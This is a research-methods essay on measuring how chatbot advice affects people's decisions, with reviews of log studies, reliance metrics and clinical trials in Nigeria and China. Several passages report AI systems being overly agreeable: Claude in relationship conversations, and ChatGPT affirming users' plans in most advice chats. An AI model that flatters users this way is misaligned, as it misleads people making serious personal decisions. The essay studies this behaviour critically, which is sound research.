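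Suicidal crises are rarer still. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* gives OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million users. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. If its classifier wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would account for two-thirds of the estimate.

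Outsiders can check very little of this. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of the companies' reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, but the newest date from 2025. Anthropic has partly addressed the criticism. In a pilot it describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside groups, including Shao's, designed their own studies of Anthropic's logs. The groups received category descriptions and totals, but not the conversations.

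Because nobody reads the conversations, mistakes in the automatic labels are hard to catch. Shao and colleagues refined each question until the model's labels matched their own on ten sample conversations, which is too few to show how often the labels are wrong across 250,000. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model told to name a problem in every conversation will name one even where nothing went wrong. A researcher who asks a model which decision the user handed over must therefore let it answer "none".

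### What the user did next

Chat logs don't record what users do after a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges in its study of personal guidance that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. OpenAI's healthcare report describes outcomes only through individual stories that the company selected. In one, a woman's mother went to hospital after ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke. The story suggests that a chatbot can help, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

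Sometimes a user comes back and tells the chatbot what happened. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for such remarks in a study of users who hand over their judgement to Claude. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and rated each for three risks:

- that the user would come away with false beliefs
- that the user would let Claude decide what was right or wrong
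- that the user would let Claude take over personal decisions or actions that depend on the user's values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of at least one kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent on healthcare and wellness, and under 1 percent on software.

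Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The model's ratings could also be wrong in either direction. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of them were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

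Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, so user satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

### Donated conversations

ChatGPT and Claude users can download their chat histories and give them to researchers. A donated history shows how one person's use changes over the years, and the researchers can ask the donor about it.

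Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who ask a model to settle a personal question for them. They counted a prompt as *oracle* use if the user wanted an interpretation, a judgement, a decision or a ready-made personal message. "Should I quit my job?" would count, but "What should I consider before quitting?" would not. They classified about 68,000 prompts from two public datasets. Oracle use made up more than 90 percent of prompts from users who wanted to interpret a situation or judge whether something was right, but only about 45 percent from users choosing what to do. More than half the time, these users wanted options or help thinking, so a study that assumes they ask for a verdict would misrepresent them.

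In a second study, 52 US adults donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Within a person's history, the odds that a personal question was oracle use rose by about 40 percent a year. Oracle use did not clearly rise as a share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the model to write personal messages for them. But the number of messages people sent about doubled each year, so the number of oracle prompts grew quickly.

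Before uploading their histories, the donors ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Across the group, asking the model to make a decision came third in their rankings but first in their messages. Some donors may have understood the categories differently from the classifier, but nearly all accepted its analysis once they saw it. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Surveys therefore probably understate how often people ask a model to decide for them.

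Another donor said they turned to AI for decisions mainly when stressed or facing a big choice. One remark is weak evidence, but if many people do this, average rates understate reliance on AI in the decisions that matter most.

We can't use the 52 donors to estimate how common any of this is in the population. The researchers accepted only people who had had more than 50 conversations and regularly used a chatbot for personal matters. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Cheng and colleagues also did not measure what the donors did with the answers. They suggest that future studies ask donors to label some of their own conversations with what they wanted and what resulted. These labels would provide some of the information missing from company logs.

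### Seven criteria

If researchers chose by volume alone, they would study meal plans before settlements. Seven questions give a better basis for choosing:

1. How many people ask a model about this decision?
2. How grave is it, and can the person undo it? A patient can often restart a medicine, but a claimant can rarely reopen a settlement.
3. How likely is the advice to change what the person does? A UK trial found that people often adopt a chatbot's advice even when the stakes are high, but some users have already decided and only want support.
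4. What help would the person otherwise have had? Some Claude users told the chatbot that they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. For them, a mediocre answer may be better than the alternative.
5. Does a professional stand between the advice and the act? A doctor can refuse to prescribe what a chatbot suggested, but nobody has to approve a patient's decision to stop taking pills.
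6. How vulnerable are the people who ask? Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations.
7. Can researchers observe the outcome?

The table rates eight decisions on these criteria. The ratings are rough judgments, though some in the second column draw on usage figures.

| Decision | How many ask | Worst case, and can the person undo it? | Could advice change it? | Other help | Professional in between? | Vulnerability | Where the outcome shows |
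|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to seek urgent care | Many | Death; no | Yes, if undecided | Nurse lines, web search | No | Mixed; some very ill | Hospital records |
| Stopping a medicine | Some | Relapse or death; sometimes | Yes | Pharmacist | No | Often long-term illness | Pharmacy refills |
| Preparing for a consultation | Many | A missed point; usually | Yes, but mostly the questions asked | Leaflets, own notes | Yes | Mixed | Visit notes, recordings |
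| Suing without a lawyer | Unclear | Lost claim, costs; rarely | Yes | Legal aid, or nobody | Only the judge, later | Often short of money | Court files |
| Accepting a settlement | Unclear | Far too little money; rarely | Yes | A lawyer, or nobody | Not without a lawyer | Often injured or in debt | Often confidential |
| Seeking help in a crisis | About 1.2 million a week on ChatGPT show signs of suicidal planning or intent | Death; no | Unknown | Crisis lines, family | No | Extreme | Service contacts; deaths are rare |
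| Ending a relationship | Many | Loss of home or family, or staying with an abuser; partly | Unknown | Friends, counsellors | No | Mixed; some in danger | Mostly the person's own account |
| Investing savings | Many | Loss of savings; slowly | Yes | An adviser, for those who can pay | Rarely | Mixed | Account records |

Urgent care and stopping a medicine do well on most criteria. In both cases the person can act alone, the harm can be permanent, and hospitals or pharmacies record at least some of the outcomes. Crisis is the most serious use in the table, but deaths are too rare for most studies to compare, so researchers would have to count an earlier event, such as calls to a crisis line.

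Researchers can't check a decision to end a relationship against a known correct answer, though they could ask whether the person later regretted it. Relationship advice is still worth studying because Anthropic found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 25 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 percent of guidance conversations overall.

For investing, evidence is missing on whether people follow chatbots' advice. Researchers at MIT Sloan fed people's own prompts to two chatbots and simulated what would happen to someone who followed the advice from age 22 to 90. In the simulation, prompts from people who knew little about finance led to almost $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who knew more. But real investors may ignore the advice or abandon it when the market falls.

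Researchers should not choose which uses to study mainly by whether they can observe an outcome. Tan, Brodeur, Chen and their colleagues all studied patients who were about to see a clinician. The visit gave researchers a place to recruit patients and something to measure afterwards. But most of those patients had already decided to seek care, so the studies could provide little evidence about whether chatbots keep people away from it.

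### A worked estimate

It makes more sense to compare uses by multiplying the number of users by the share who face the decision, the share whose choice changes, and the harm from a wrong choice. Adding up ratings would be misleading, because a grave decision could score highly even if advice never changes it, which would make it a poor subject. The table shows the multiplication for urgent care, with "serious harm" meaning death or lasting injury.

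| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask ChatGPT about health each week | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million | OpenAI: one in four of 800 million |
| Share who ask about a new or unexpected symptom | 1.8% | 3.6% | 7.2% | Costa-Gomes and colleagues: the middle value, halved and doubled |
| Share of those whose choice about care changes | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | Invented |
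| Serious harms per wrong choice | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | Invented |

The 3.6 percent comes from Copilot, where 10.9 percent of health conversations were about symptoms and similar concerns, and 32.7 percent of those were about new or unexpected ones. Because it is a share of Copilot conversations, it is only a rough guide to the share of ChatGPT users.

With the middle values, 7.2 million people a week ask the chatbot about a new symptom, and 360,000 of them change what they do. If every change were for the worse, about 1,800 people a week would suffer serious harm. But some changes are for the better, because some people go to hospital when the chatbot tells them to. If 60 percent of the changes are for the worse and 40 percent for the better, and a good change prevents as much harm as a bad one causes, the chatbot causes a net 360 serious harms a week. If the percentages are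 reversed, it prevents a net 360.

A study would be most useful if it measured the balance between good and bad changes in people's decisions, because only that balance determines whether the overall effect is a harm or a benefit. The other inputs also cost less to estimate. AI companies could count the people who ask about new symptoms, and doctors could use existing patient records to estimate the harm from delayed care. Researchers need a field experiment to measure the balance. It is the difference between the experiment's two groups in the share of people who choose wrongly, so researchers don't need to know which individuals changed their minds.

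That difference may be small. If 5 percent of people change their choice and the changes split 60 to 40, the share who choose wrongly moves by 1 percentage point. If 20 percent would choose wrongly without the chatbot, a trial would need about 25,000 people with new symptoms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The Oxford study had 600 answers per group. For a trial that large, researchers would have to rely largely on records that hospitals and insurers already keep, and they couldn't tell from those records whether the people who went to hospital, or those who stayed away, had chosen correctly.

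## Deciding what to measure

Before starting a trial of that size, researchers have to decide what to measure. They can ask people what they thought of the advice, ask what they intend to do, ask later what they did, check records of what they did, or wait to see how things turned out. Each measure in this list is closer to what matters than the one before it, but usually takes more money, time and participants.

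### From ratings to final results

Users' ratings of the advice are a poor guide to whether it helped, though they are easy to collect with one question at the end of a chat. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. When answers are that uniform, a survey can hardly distinguish a good chatbot from a mediocre one.

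Measuring stated intentions takes another question or two, ideally one before the advice and one after. Much of the research measures nothing beyond intentions. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that the surveys and experiments it covers on symptom advice relied largely on intentions and rarely observed whether people followed the advice.

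Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, compared intentions with actions among adults who used a symptom checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Before and after the assessment, participants said where they planned to seek care. The researchers then searched CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed the people who had none. Of the 659 people with a second answer and a known action, only 45.4 percent did what they had said they would.

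On average, plans and actions also moved in opposite directions. After the assessment, the share of people planning to see a specialist rose from 53.0 to 57.3 percent. But among the 717 people whose first plans and actions were both known, about half had first planned to see a specialist and only 29.8 percent did. In the same group, 16.3 percent had planned a primary care visit and 42.1 percent made one. If the study had ended when people were asked about their plans a second time, the tool would have appeared to send people to specialists. The app itself may have caused the difference between plans and actions, because it offered booking links only after people had answered that second question. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway.

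Asking people what they did requires a follow-up message and some waiting. It covers actions that no record contains, such as staying at home. But people forget, make their actions sound better than they were, or don't reply, and trials that rely on people's own reports of whether they followed advice have all of these problems.

Recorded actions don't depend on memory, but researchers need permission to link records, and records have gaps. Cotte and colleagues could not find out what 749 of their 1,470 participants did, because these people neither visited CUF nor answered the email. Hospital admissions were even harder to trace, because CUF asks for a large deposit before admitting a patient, so many people go to public hospitals, whose records the researchers could not see. A low number of admissions in CUF's records could therefore look like evidence of safety when patients had gone elsewhere.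 Three senior physicians judged from the notes whether each visit was a good idea, but they could not judge the decisions of the 50 people who had stayed at home, because there were no notes.

Measuring final results, such as a heart attack or a lost home, can require extremely large studies. Detecting a rise in wrong choices from 20 to 21 percent takes about 25,000 people per group. If one wrong choice in 200 leads to serious harm, the same rise increases the share of people harmed from 0.100 to 0.105 percent. Researchers would need more than six million people per group to detect that increase.

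Researchers often settle for measuring a stand-in for the result that matters, such as the quality of a doctor's notes instead of the patient's health. (Medical researchers call this a surrogate outcome.) A stand-in can be correlated with the result and still mislead. Careful doctors may write good notes and also have healthier patients, but a language model can improve the notes without making anybody more careful. Notes are a particularly risky stand-in here because language models are best at writing. A trial in Kenya found better notes but no change in patients' outcomes.

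### Weight of advice

When a choice is a number, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

Suppose a tenant is ready to accept £600 to settle a dispute over her deposit. A chatbot suggests holding out for £1,000, and she settles for £700. The weight she gave the advice is (700 − 600) / (1,000 − 600), or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), an early study of this kind, found that people tended to give advice less weight than their own opinion, which corresponds to a weight below 0.5.

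The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first choice. If the chatbot's advice is also £600, the tenant's weight is undefined because the calculation divides by zero. If the advice is £610 and she settles for £700 for some other reason, her weight is 10. Researchers often drop cases with a small gap and limit the remaining weights to between 0 and 1, but dropping those cases removes the people whose plans the advice confirmed.

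Advice that confirms a person's first answer can matter a good deal. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people were much more likely to keep their first answer when the advice was close to it. Such advice also made them more confident in that answer. A tenant who was wavering over the £600 might sign the agreement because the chatbot called it fair, but the formula would record no influence.

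Averages can also hide how individuals responded. Himmelstein (2022) points out that cases with a weight of zero heavily influence the mean. A mean of 0.25 could come from a group in which everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from one in which a quarter of the people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. The second group is more worrying if the advice is dangerous.

The measure also requires people to make a choice before they see the advice. Researchers can ask for one in an experiment, though people who have just committed themselves to an answer may be less willing to change it. At home, many people ask a chatbot before they have any plan. The formula also covers only people who receive advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 participants in which getting advice from a personal AI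 sometimes took an extra step. Some participants didn't try to get it, and others tried and failed.

Many important decisions are choices between options rather than numbers, such as whether the woman with the tight chest goes to hospital. For these decisions, researchers can use the *switch fraction*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of decisions people changed to match the advice, divided by the number in which they first disagreed with it.

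### Following good advice and bad

Weight of advice and the switch fraction measure how much people follow a model, but not whether they should have. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it with two rates, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance:

right advice accepted = people who switched from a wrong first choice to right advice / everyone with a wrong first choice who received right advice

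wrong advice rejected = people who kept a right first choice despite wrong advice / everyone with a right first choice who received wrong advice

In the invented example below, a chatbot gives the same advice to two similar groups of 200 people, cautiously to one group and confidently to the other. Everyone's first choice differs from the chatbot's advice. In each group, the advice is correct for 100 people and wrong for the other 100, whose first choices were correct.

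| | Cautious wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Followed the advice | 60 + 20 = 80 of 200 (40%) | 70 + 50 = 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Made the right choice in the end | 60 + 80 = 140 of 200 (70%) | 70 + 50 = 120 of 200 (60%) |

With the confident wording, more people follow the advice but fewer choose correctly. A company that tracked only advice-following would pick the worse version. But the result depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it were right in 180 of the 200 disagreements and the two rates stayed the same, 62 percent of people would choose correctly with the cautious wording and 68 percent with the confident one. Researchers therefore need to report both rates, along with the chatbot's accuracy when people disagree with it.

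Asking people how much they trust the model is no substitute for measuring their decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may put great trust in a system that agrees with them, without checking its advice. They found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions, and 20 of those used novices, so we can learn little from them about doctors or judges.

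The two rates leave out people who first chose wrongly and then received wrong advice. Where answers can be more or less wrong, researchers can give partial credit. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) does this in its estimation task, counting a switch as good reliance if the advice was closer to the truth than the first answer, even if the advice was still wrong. The rates also treat all mistakes alike, although ignoring correct advice to call an ambulance is much worse than ignoring correct advice to stay at home. To calculate the rates, researchers also need to know the right answer, which can be difficult to establish even when the patient can be examined in person.

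### The clinic study in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, applied several measures to the same decisions in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker took a history and drafted a plan covering diagnosis, tests and treatment. A language model commented on the draft through the clinic's record system, and the health worker then revised the plan. The researchers had trained the health workers to treat the comments as possibly flawed and adopt only those they agreed with.

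No patient received care based on either version. A physician independently examined and treated each patient. This protected the patients from bad advice, but it also meant the study could not measure the effect on their health.

The researchers used a paired design, comparing two plans for the same patient, one from before the model's comments and one from after. Differences between patients or between health workers therefore can't explain the result, and the study needs fewer patients than one with two separate groups. However, the first plan may differ from what a health worker would write with no model available, because someone who expects feedback may write less carefully.

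**Blinding.** Later that day or the next, the physician rated both plans, which the system had labelled A and B. The physicians did not know which plan the health worker had written with the model's help, so their opinions of AI should not have affected the ratings. But when they were willing to guess, they identified the assisted plan 58 percent of the time, somewhat better than chance. They also gave better ratings to plans they believed were assisted, though they may have assumed that the better plan was the assisted one. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

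The system was supposed to label the two plans A and B at random, but for almost four weeks a software error made the unassisted plan A every time, so physicians always read it first. Physicians were 7 percentage points less likely to judge a plan the less harmful of the two if they read it first, and only 3 points more likely if it was made with the model's help. The 3-point difference could be due to chance. Keeping the early ratings would therefore have made the model look better than it was. The researchers left those visits out of every analysis of the physicians' ratings, which reduced the sample from 660 to 491, and registered this decision when they discovered the error. Physicians considered 24 percent of the remaining patients seriously ill, compared with 33 percent of the full sample. For comparisons that did not involve a physician's rating, the researchers used all 660 visits.

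After reading the model's comments, health workers changed the prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, the diagnoses for 41 percent and the tests for 33 percent. Whether these changes were improvements depends on the measure.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Health workers' own view after each visit | The model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors reading the notes of 59 patients | Plans with an error fell by 15.8 percentage points, from 63.4% |
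| Physicians who had examined the same 59 patients | Plans with an error fell by 3.6 points, from 93.2%; could be chance |
| Physicians' ratings across the blinded sample | Plans with an error fell by 0.9 points, from 64.2%; could be chance |
| Laboratory tests for three conditions | Fewer negative malaria tests, more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infection, no clear change in treatment errors |

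The physicians did notice some small changes. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points. The number of tests they considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

### Why the measures disagreed

The health workers' answers were probably too favourable. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5 percent of visits, but in the exit survey 56 percent said its feedback had contained errors. Reporting an error during a visit required them to write an explanation, which may have discouraged them.

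The disagreement between the two groups of doctors is harder to resolve. The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers chose cases where the treating physician had given the unassisted plan a high harm rating or had rated the two plans very differently. But both groups rated the same patients, so the selection can't by itself explain why they disagreed. Chance may explain some of the disagreement, since with so few patients the physicians' ratings are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 points in the share of plans with errors to a rise of about 6.

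The researchers read the cases and found that the difference came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often prompted health workers to act on it, even though its instructions listed high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient showed signs of a severe heart condition. The academic doctors expected more benefit from the extra care than the treating physicians did. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the physicians had met the patients and may have known that they had come for another reason or were unlikely to keep taking the pills. The study can't show which group was right, because nobody tracked whether the patients had fewer strokes.

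Laboratory tests avoid such differences of opinion, but the study's tests covered only three conditions. After the model's comments, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. That is a lower rate than was found by testing everyone with relevant symptoms, so the model was not directing tests to the patients more likely to have anaemia. The health workers also removed about 30 malaria tests, all but one of them unnecessary. In that one case, the model had advised confirming malaria with a positive test before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria. Partly because the study took place in the dry season, only 15 patients tested positive for malaria, too few to detect a moderate improvement in finding cases.

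Abaluck and colleagues checked whether the health workers could tell good advice from bad. A second language model classed a comment as helpful if following it would bring the plan closer to the physician's, and unhelpful if it would move the plan further away. Health workers followed about 37 percent of the helpful comments and 34 percent of the unhelpful ones. They were more selective about medicines, where they followed 52 percent of the helpful comments and 35 percent of the unhelpful ones. They hardly distinguished between the two for laboratory tests, where the figures were 48 and 45 percent.

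These rates use the physician's plan as the right answer, but it was not always right. The physicians had ordered an anaemia test for only four of the 49 patients who tested positive for anaemia. A model that correctly suggested more of these tests would have scored lower for disagreeing with the physicians. Agreement with an expert is also a stand-in outcome, and researchers can judge how good it is only by checking it against something else.

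### Praise without a change in behaviour

The health workers praised the model and also changed many of their plans. In other cases, people praise the advice and then do what they would have done without it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision beforehand with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant, or with nobody. The final sample of 572 people included about 150 who served as the human advisers.

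People rated the chatbot far above the human advisers. Its average score for trustworthiness was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.35 for the humans. The gaps were about as large for rationality and for how convincing the advice was. The chatbot wrote roughly eight times as many words and gave more facts and reasons.

But the donations did not differ significantly. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. Each participant had only a chance of winning, but these were choices about real money because the researchers would have honoured the winner's decision. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the chatbot could still have reduced the average donation by as much as £10 or increased it by about £1, compared with no advice.

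The researchers also asked the model the donation question directly, and it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with people, when it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers' average of £35.90. Maier and colleagues think that the model adapted to the person it was talking to. It affirmed what people planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Someone who had tested the model only on its own would have expected it to press people to give everything away.

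This is also a problem for weight of advice, which treats the advice as a fixed point that people move towards. Suppose a participant first plans to give £25, hears a suggestion of £37 and gives £30. Her weight of advice is 5/12, or 0.42. If a researcher instead used the £97 that the model suggests outside the conversation, it would be 5/72, or 0.07. Researchers need to use the advice from the actual conversation. Even then, the weight can be misleading if the model suggested £37 because she had already mentioned £25.

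### Decisions with no right answer

Appropriate reliance is undefined for decisions such as how much of a lottery prize to give away or whether to end a marriage. Researchers can ask instead whether people regret the choice, how torn they feel about it, whether it fits their values, or whether they later reverse it. Each measure rests on an assumption about what a good decision is.

Researchers use regret questionnaires to ask people, some time after a decision, whether they would make the same choice again. This assumes that people can judge the decision separately from how it turned out. A man who leaves a bad marriage and then loses his job may regret the divorce, though it did not cause the job loss. He also can't compare his life with the one he would have had if he had stayed. The answer may depend on when researchers ask, so they should fix the date in advance and use the same one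 for every group.

Decisional conflict is the unease that people feel while choosing. Questionnaires ask whether they feel informed, know what matters most to them and feel sure about the choice. Researchers usually treat less conflict as an improvement. That is reasonable when testing a leaflet that explains two treatments, but risky when testing a chatbot that agrees with its users, because reassurance can remove the unease without improving the decision. Someone thinking of going back to a violent partner may have good reason to feel torn. Maier and colleagues measured a similar outcome, people's confidence in their donation decision, and found no significant difference between the groups.

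To measure whether a decision fits a person's values, researchers ask what matters to them, such as their children's stability, their independence or money, and later check whether the choice matches. They need to ask before the person talks to the model, because the conversation may change both the stated values and the choice, which would then match whatever the person decides. The method assumes that people know their values in advance and that a researcher can tell which option serves them. Both assumptions are doubtful for a decision as large as a divorce, and some people change their minds about what matters because they have thought about it properly.

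Later reversals are useful to measure because they sometimes appear in records, such as when a couple withdraws a divorce petition, an investor sells a fund after a month, or an employee asks for the old job back. But they are an imperfect measure of mistakes, because people may reverse a sensible decision when their circumstances change, or keep a bad one because they can't afford to undo it. A study of legal settlements, which are hard to undo, would find almost no reversals, however poor the advice had been.

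## Randomly offering the model to the public

After choosing a measure, researchers need a comparison. The most direct way to get one is to randomly offer a chatbot to some people and not others, then compare what the two groups do. People can ignore the offer, as they could outside a study. This keeps the setting natural but makes the results harder to interpret, because many people who are offered the chatbot never use it.

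### Two rounds of randomisation

Chen and colleagues ran their trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan between 2 June and 3 July 2025. Patients there book directly with a specialist, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. The researchers first randomised the physicians, assigning 117 to see some patients with chatbot access and 62 to see none. They then randomised the online appointments with those 117. For half of these appointments, the patient received a link to a medical chatbot straight after booking, on average about a day before the visit. The hospital also sent these patients a message encouraging them to use the chatbot.

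| Group | Physician | Patient | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | One of the 117 | Received the link | 5,828 |
| Not offered | One of the 117 | No link | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | One of the 62 | No link | 6,010 |

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the offer. The same physicians treated both groups, so it doesn't matter that some physicians prescribe far more than others. If the researchers had randomised only the physicians (a form of cluster randomisation), that variation would have made the estimate much less precise.

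Comparing the second and third groups shows whether there was any spillover, meaning an effect on people who did not get the chatbot themselves. Neither group had the link, but the second group's physicians were also seeing patients who did. If those physicians had started prescribing less to all their patients, prescriptions would have fallen in the second group too, and the comparison between the first two groups would have understated the chatbot's effect.

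The study leaves out children and the roughly one-third of patients who walk in without an online appointment. It also randomised each appointment separately, so someone who booked twice could have the chatbot for the first visit but not the second, and might still remember its advice. When Chen and colleagues analysed only each patient's first visit, the main results held, with prescriptions falling by 3.7 percentage points and testing rising by 3.6.

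### What the offer changed

| What happened at or after the visit | Average across the first two groups | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points; could be chance |

Patients in the offered group used the chatbot before 998 of their 5,828 visits (17.1 percent). In 81.5 percent of the conversations, there was just one message and one reply. Patients typically described a symptom and asked what was causing it.

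It was usually the chatbot that raised the subject of treatment. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines or tests in about one message in ten, while the chatbot mentioned each in nearly six replies in ten. When it mentioned a test, it recommended it without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. When it mentioned medicines, it usually added a warning, doing so in 70 percent of cases for ordinary medicines, 88 percent for antibiotics and 91 percent for traditional Chinese medicine. Patients then received fewer medicines and more tests, in line with the advice.

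Chen and colleagues attribute this slant to AI companies' fear of being sued. A company might be liable if its model recommends a harmful drug, but an unnecessary test costs it nothing. The researchers also sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests freely. When the models mentioned medicines, they recommended them without a warning in 10 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model. The researchers argue that a neutral reading of the medical evidence would not vary so much between models. The variation is good evidence that design choices affect how cautious a model is, but it doesn't show that the motive was liability. A company might also want its model to be careful about drugs because the model can't examine the patient.

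Whether the slant caused the change in care is less certain, because the trial randomized access to the chatbot but not the direction of its advice. The trial's public registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), lists prescriptions and tests among the main outcomes. But the stated aim is to test whether the chatbot improves the quality of care, and the registration doesn't mention which way the advice might lean. The slant is therefore a plausible explanation of the results rather than a prediction that they confirmed.

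### Which physicians changed, and for how long

The effect of the offer depended strongly on the physician's attitude. Among physicians who said that patients' own medical knowledge was very helpful, the offer reduced prescriptions by about 10 percentage points and increased testing by about 9. Among the others, prescriptions fell by 3.5 points and testing hardly changed. The offer also had less effect on physicians who strongly agreed that patients should closely follow their recommendations.

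The researchers asked about these attitudes after the trial, so a month of seeing better-prepared patients could have influenced the answers. Prescribing records from before the trial avoid this problem. Among physicians who had prescribed more traditional Chinese medicine than the median for their department, the offer reduced such prescriptions by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 points among the rest. The chatbot seems to have had a larger effect on these physicians because they had more such prescribing to cut.

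Chen and colleagues found no sign of spillover. Patients without the chatbot received similar care whether or not their physician was also seeing patients who had it. The small overall difference between the two groups of physicians disappeared when the trial ended.

However, the physicians had met very few chatbot users. The 998 visits were spread across 117 physicians, an average of eight or nine each over the month, or about two a week. A physician could easily treat those patients as exceptions. Physicians might change their habits if half of all patients arrived with a chatbot's advice, but we can't tell from this trial whether they would.

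The effect on patients may have lasted longer. From October to December, those who had originally received the offer were no less likely to get a prescription at a hospital visit, but their visits were 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. This difference is of borderline statistical significance. If the difference is real, some patients may have learned to ask for tests or gone on to use other chatbots.

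### Why the trial can't say whether patients were better off

In a survey, 84.5 percent of patients who had been offered the chatbot said they intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with about 90 percent of the other patients. Slightly fewer were very satisfied with their visit (83.3 percent, compared with about 86), though this difference could be due to chance. Only 13 percent of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lowest among those offered the chatbot, so the people who replied may not be typical.

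The hospital's records, which cover everyone, show no matching change in behaviour. Patients in the offered group were as likely as the others to buy their prescribed medicines and to have the tests their physicians ordered. The physicians, who did not know about the experiment, tended to report that patients in the offered group described their symptoms more clearly but complied less. Only 171 physicians answered, so these differences are uncertain too.

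Chen and colleagues do not say whether the offer helped or harmed patients, because the records contain what physicians prescribed but not what patients needed. Doctors in China widely overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for people who needed them. An extra test may find a disease early or only cost money. The possible fall in return visits is also ambiguous, since patients may stay away because they have recovered or because they have gone elsewhere for care.

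Researchers could have learned more by asking independent physicians to review a sample of visits from both groups, without knowing which group each visit came from, and judge whether each prescription and test was justified. The study in Nigerian clinics suggests that such reviewers may disagree, but a large fall in unjustified prescriptions would still be much easier to interpret than a fall in the total number of prescriptions.

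### From the effect of the offer to the effect on users

The 4.6-point fall is an average over everyone who was offered the chatbot, including the 83 percent who ignored it. A hospital deciding whether to send out such links needs this average, because many of its own patients would ignore them too. A patient about to use the chatbot would instead want to know its effect on people who use it.

To estimate this, imagine 1,000 visits for which the patient gets the link. At the trial's rate, patients use the chatbot before 171 of them and ignore it before 829. Prescriptions fall by 46 visits in total. If the offer made no difference to the 829, all 46 must come from the 171, and 46 divided by 171 is about 27 percent. In general:

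effect on users = effect of the offer / take-up = 4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

The same calculation gives an increase in testing of about 16 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the two kinds of effect separately, because each is relevant to a different question.

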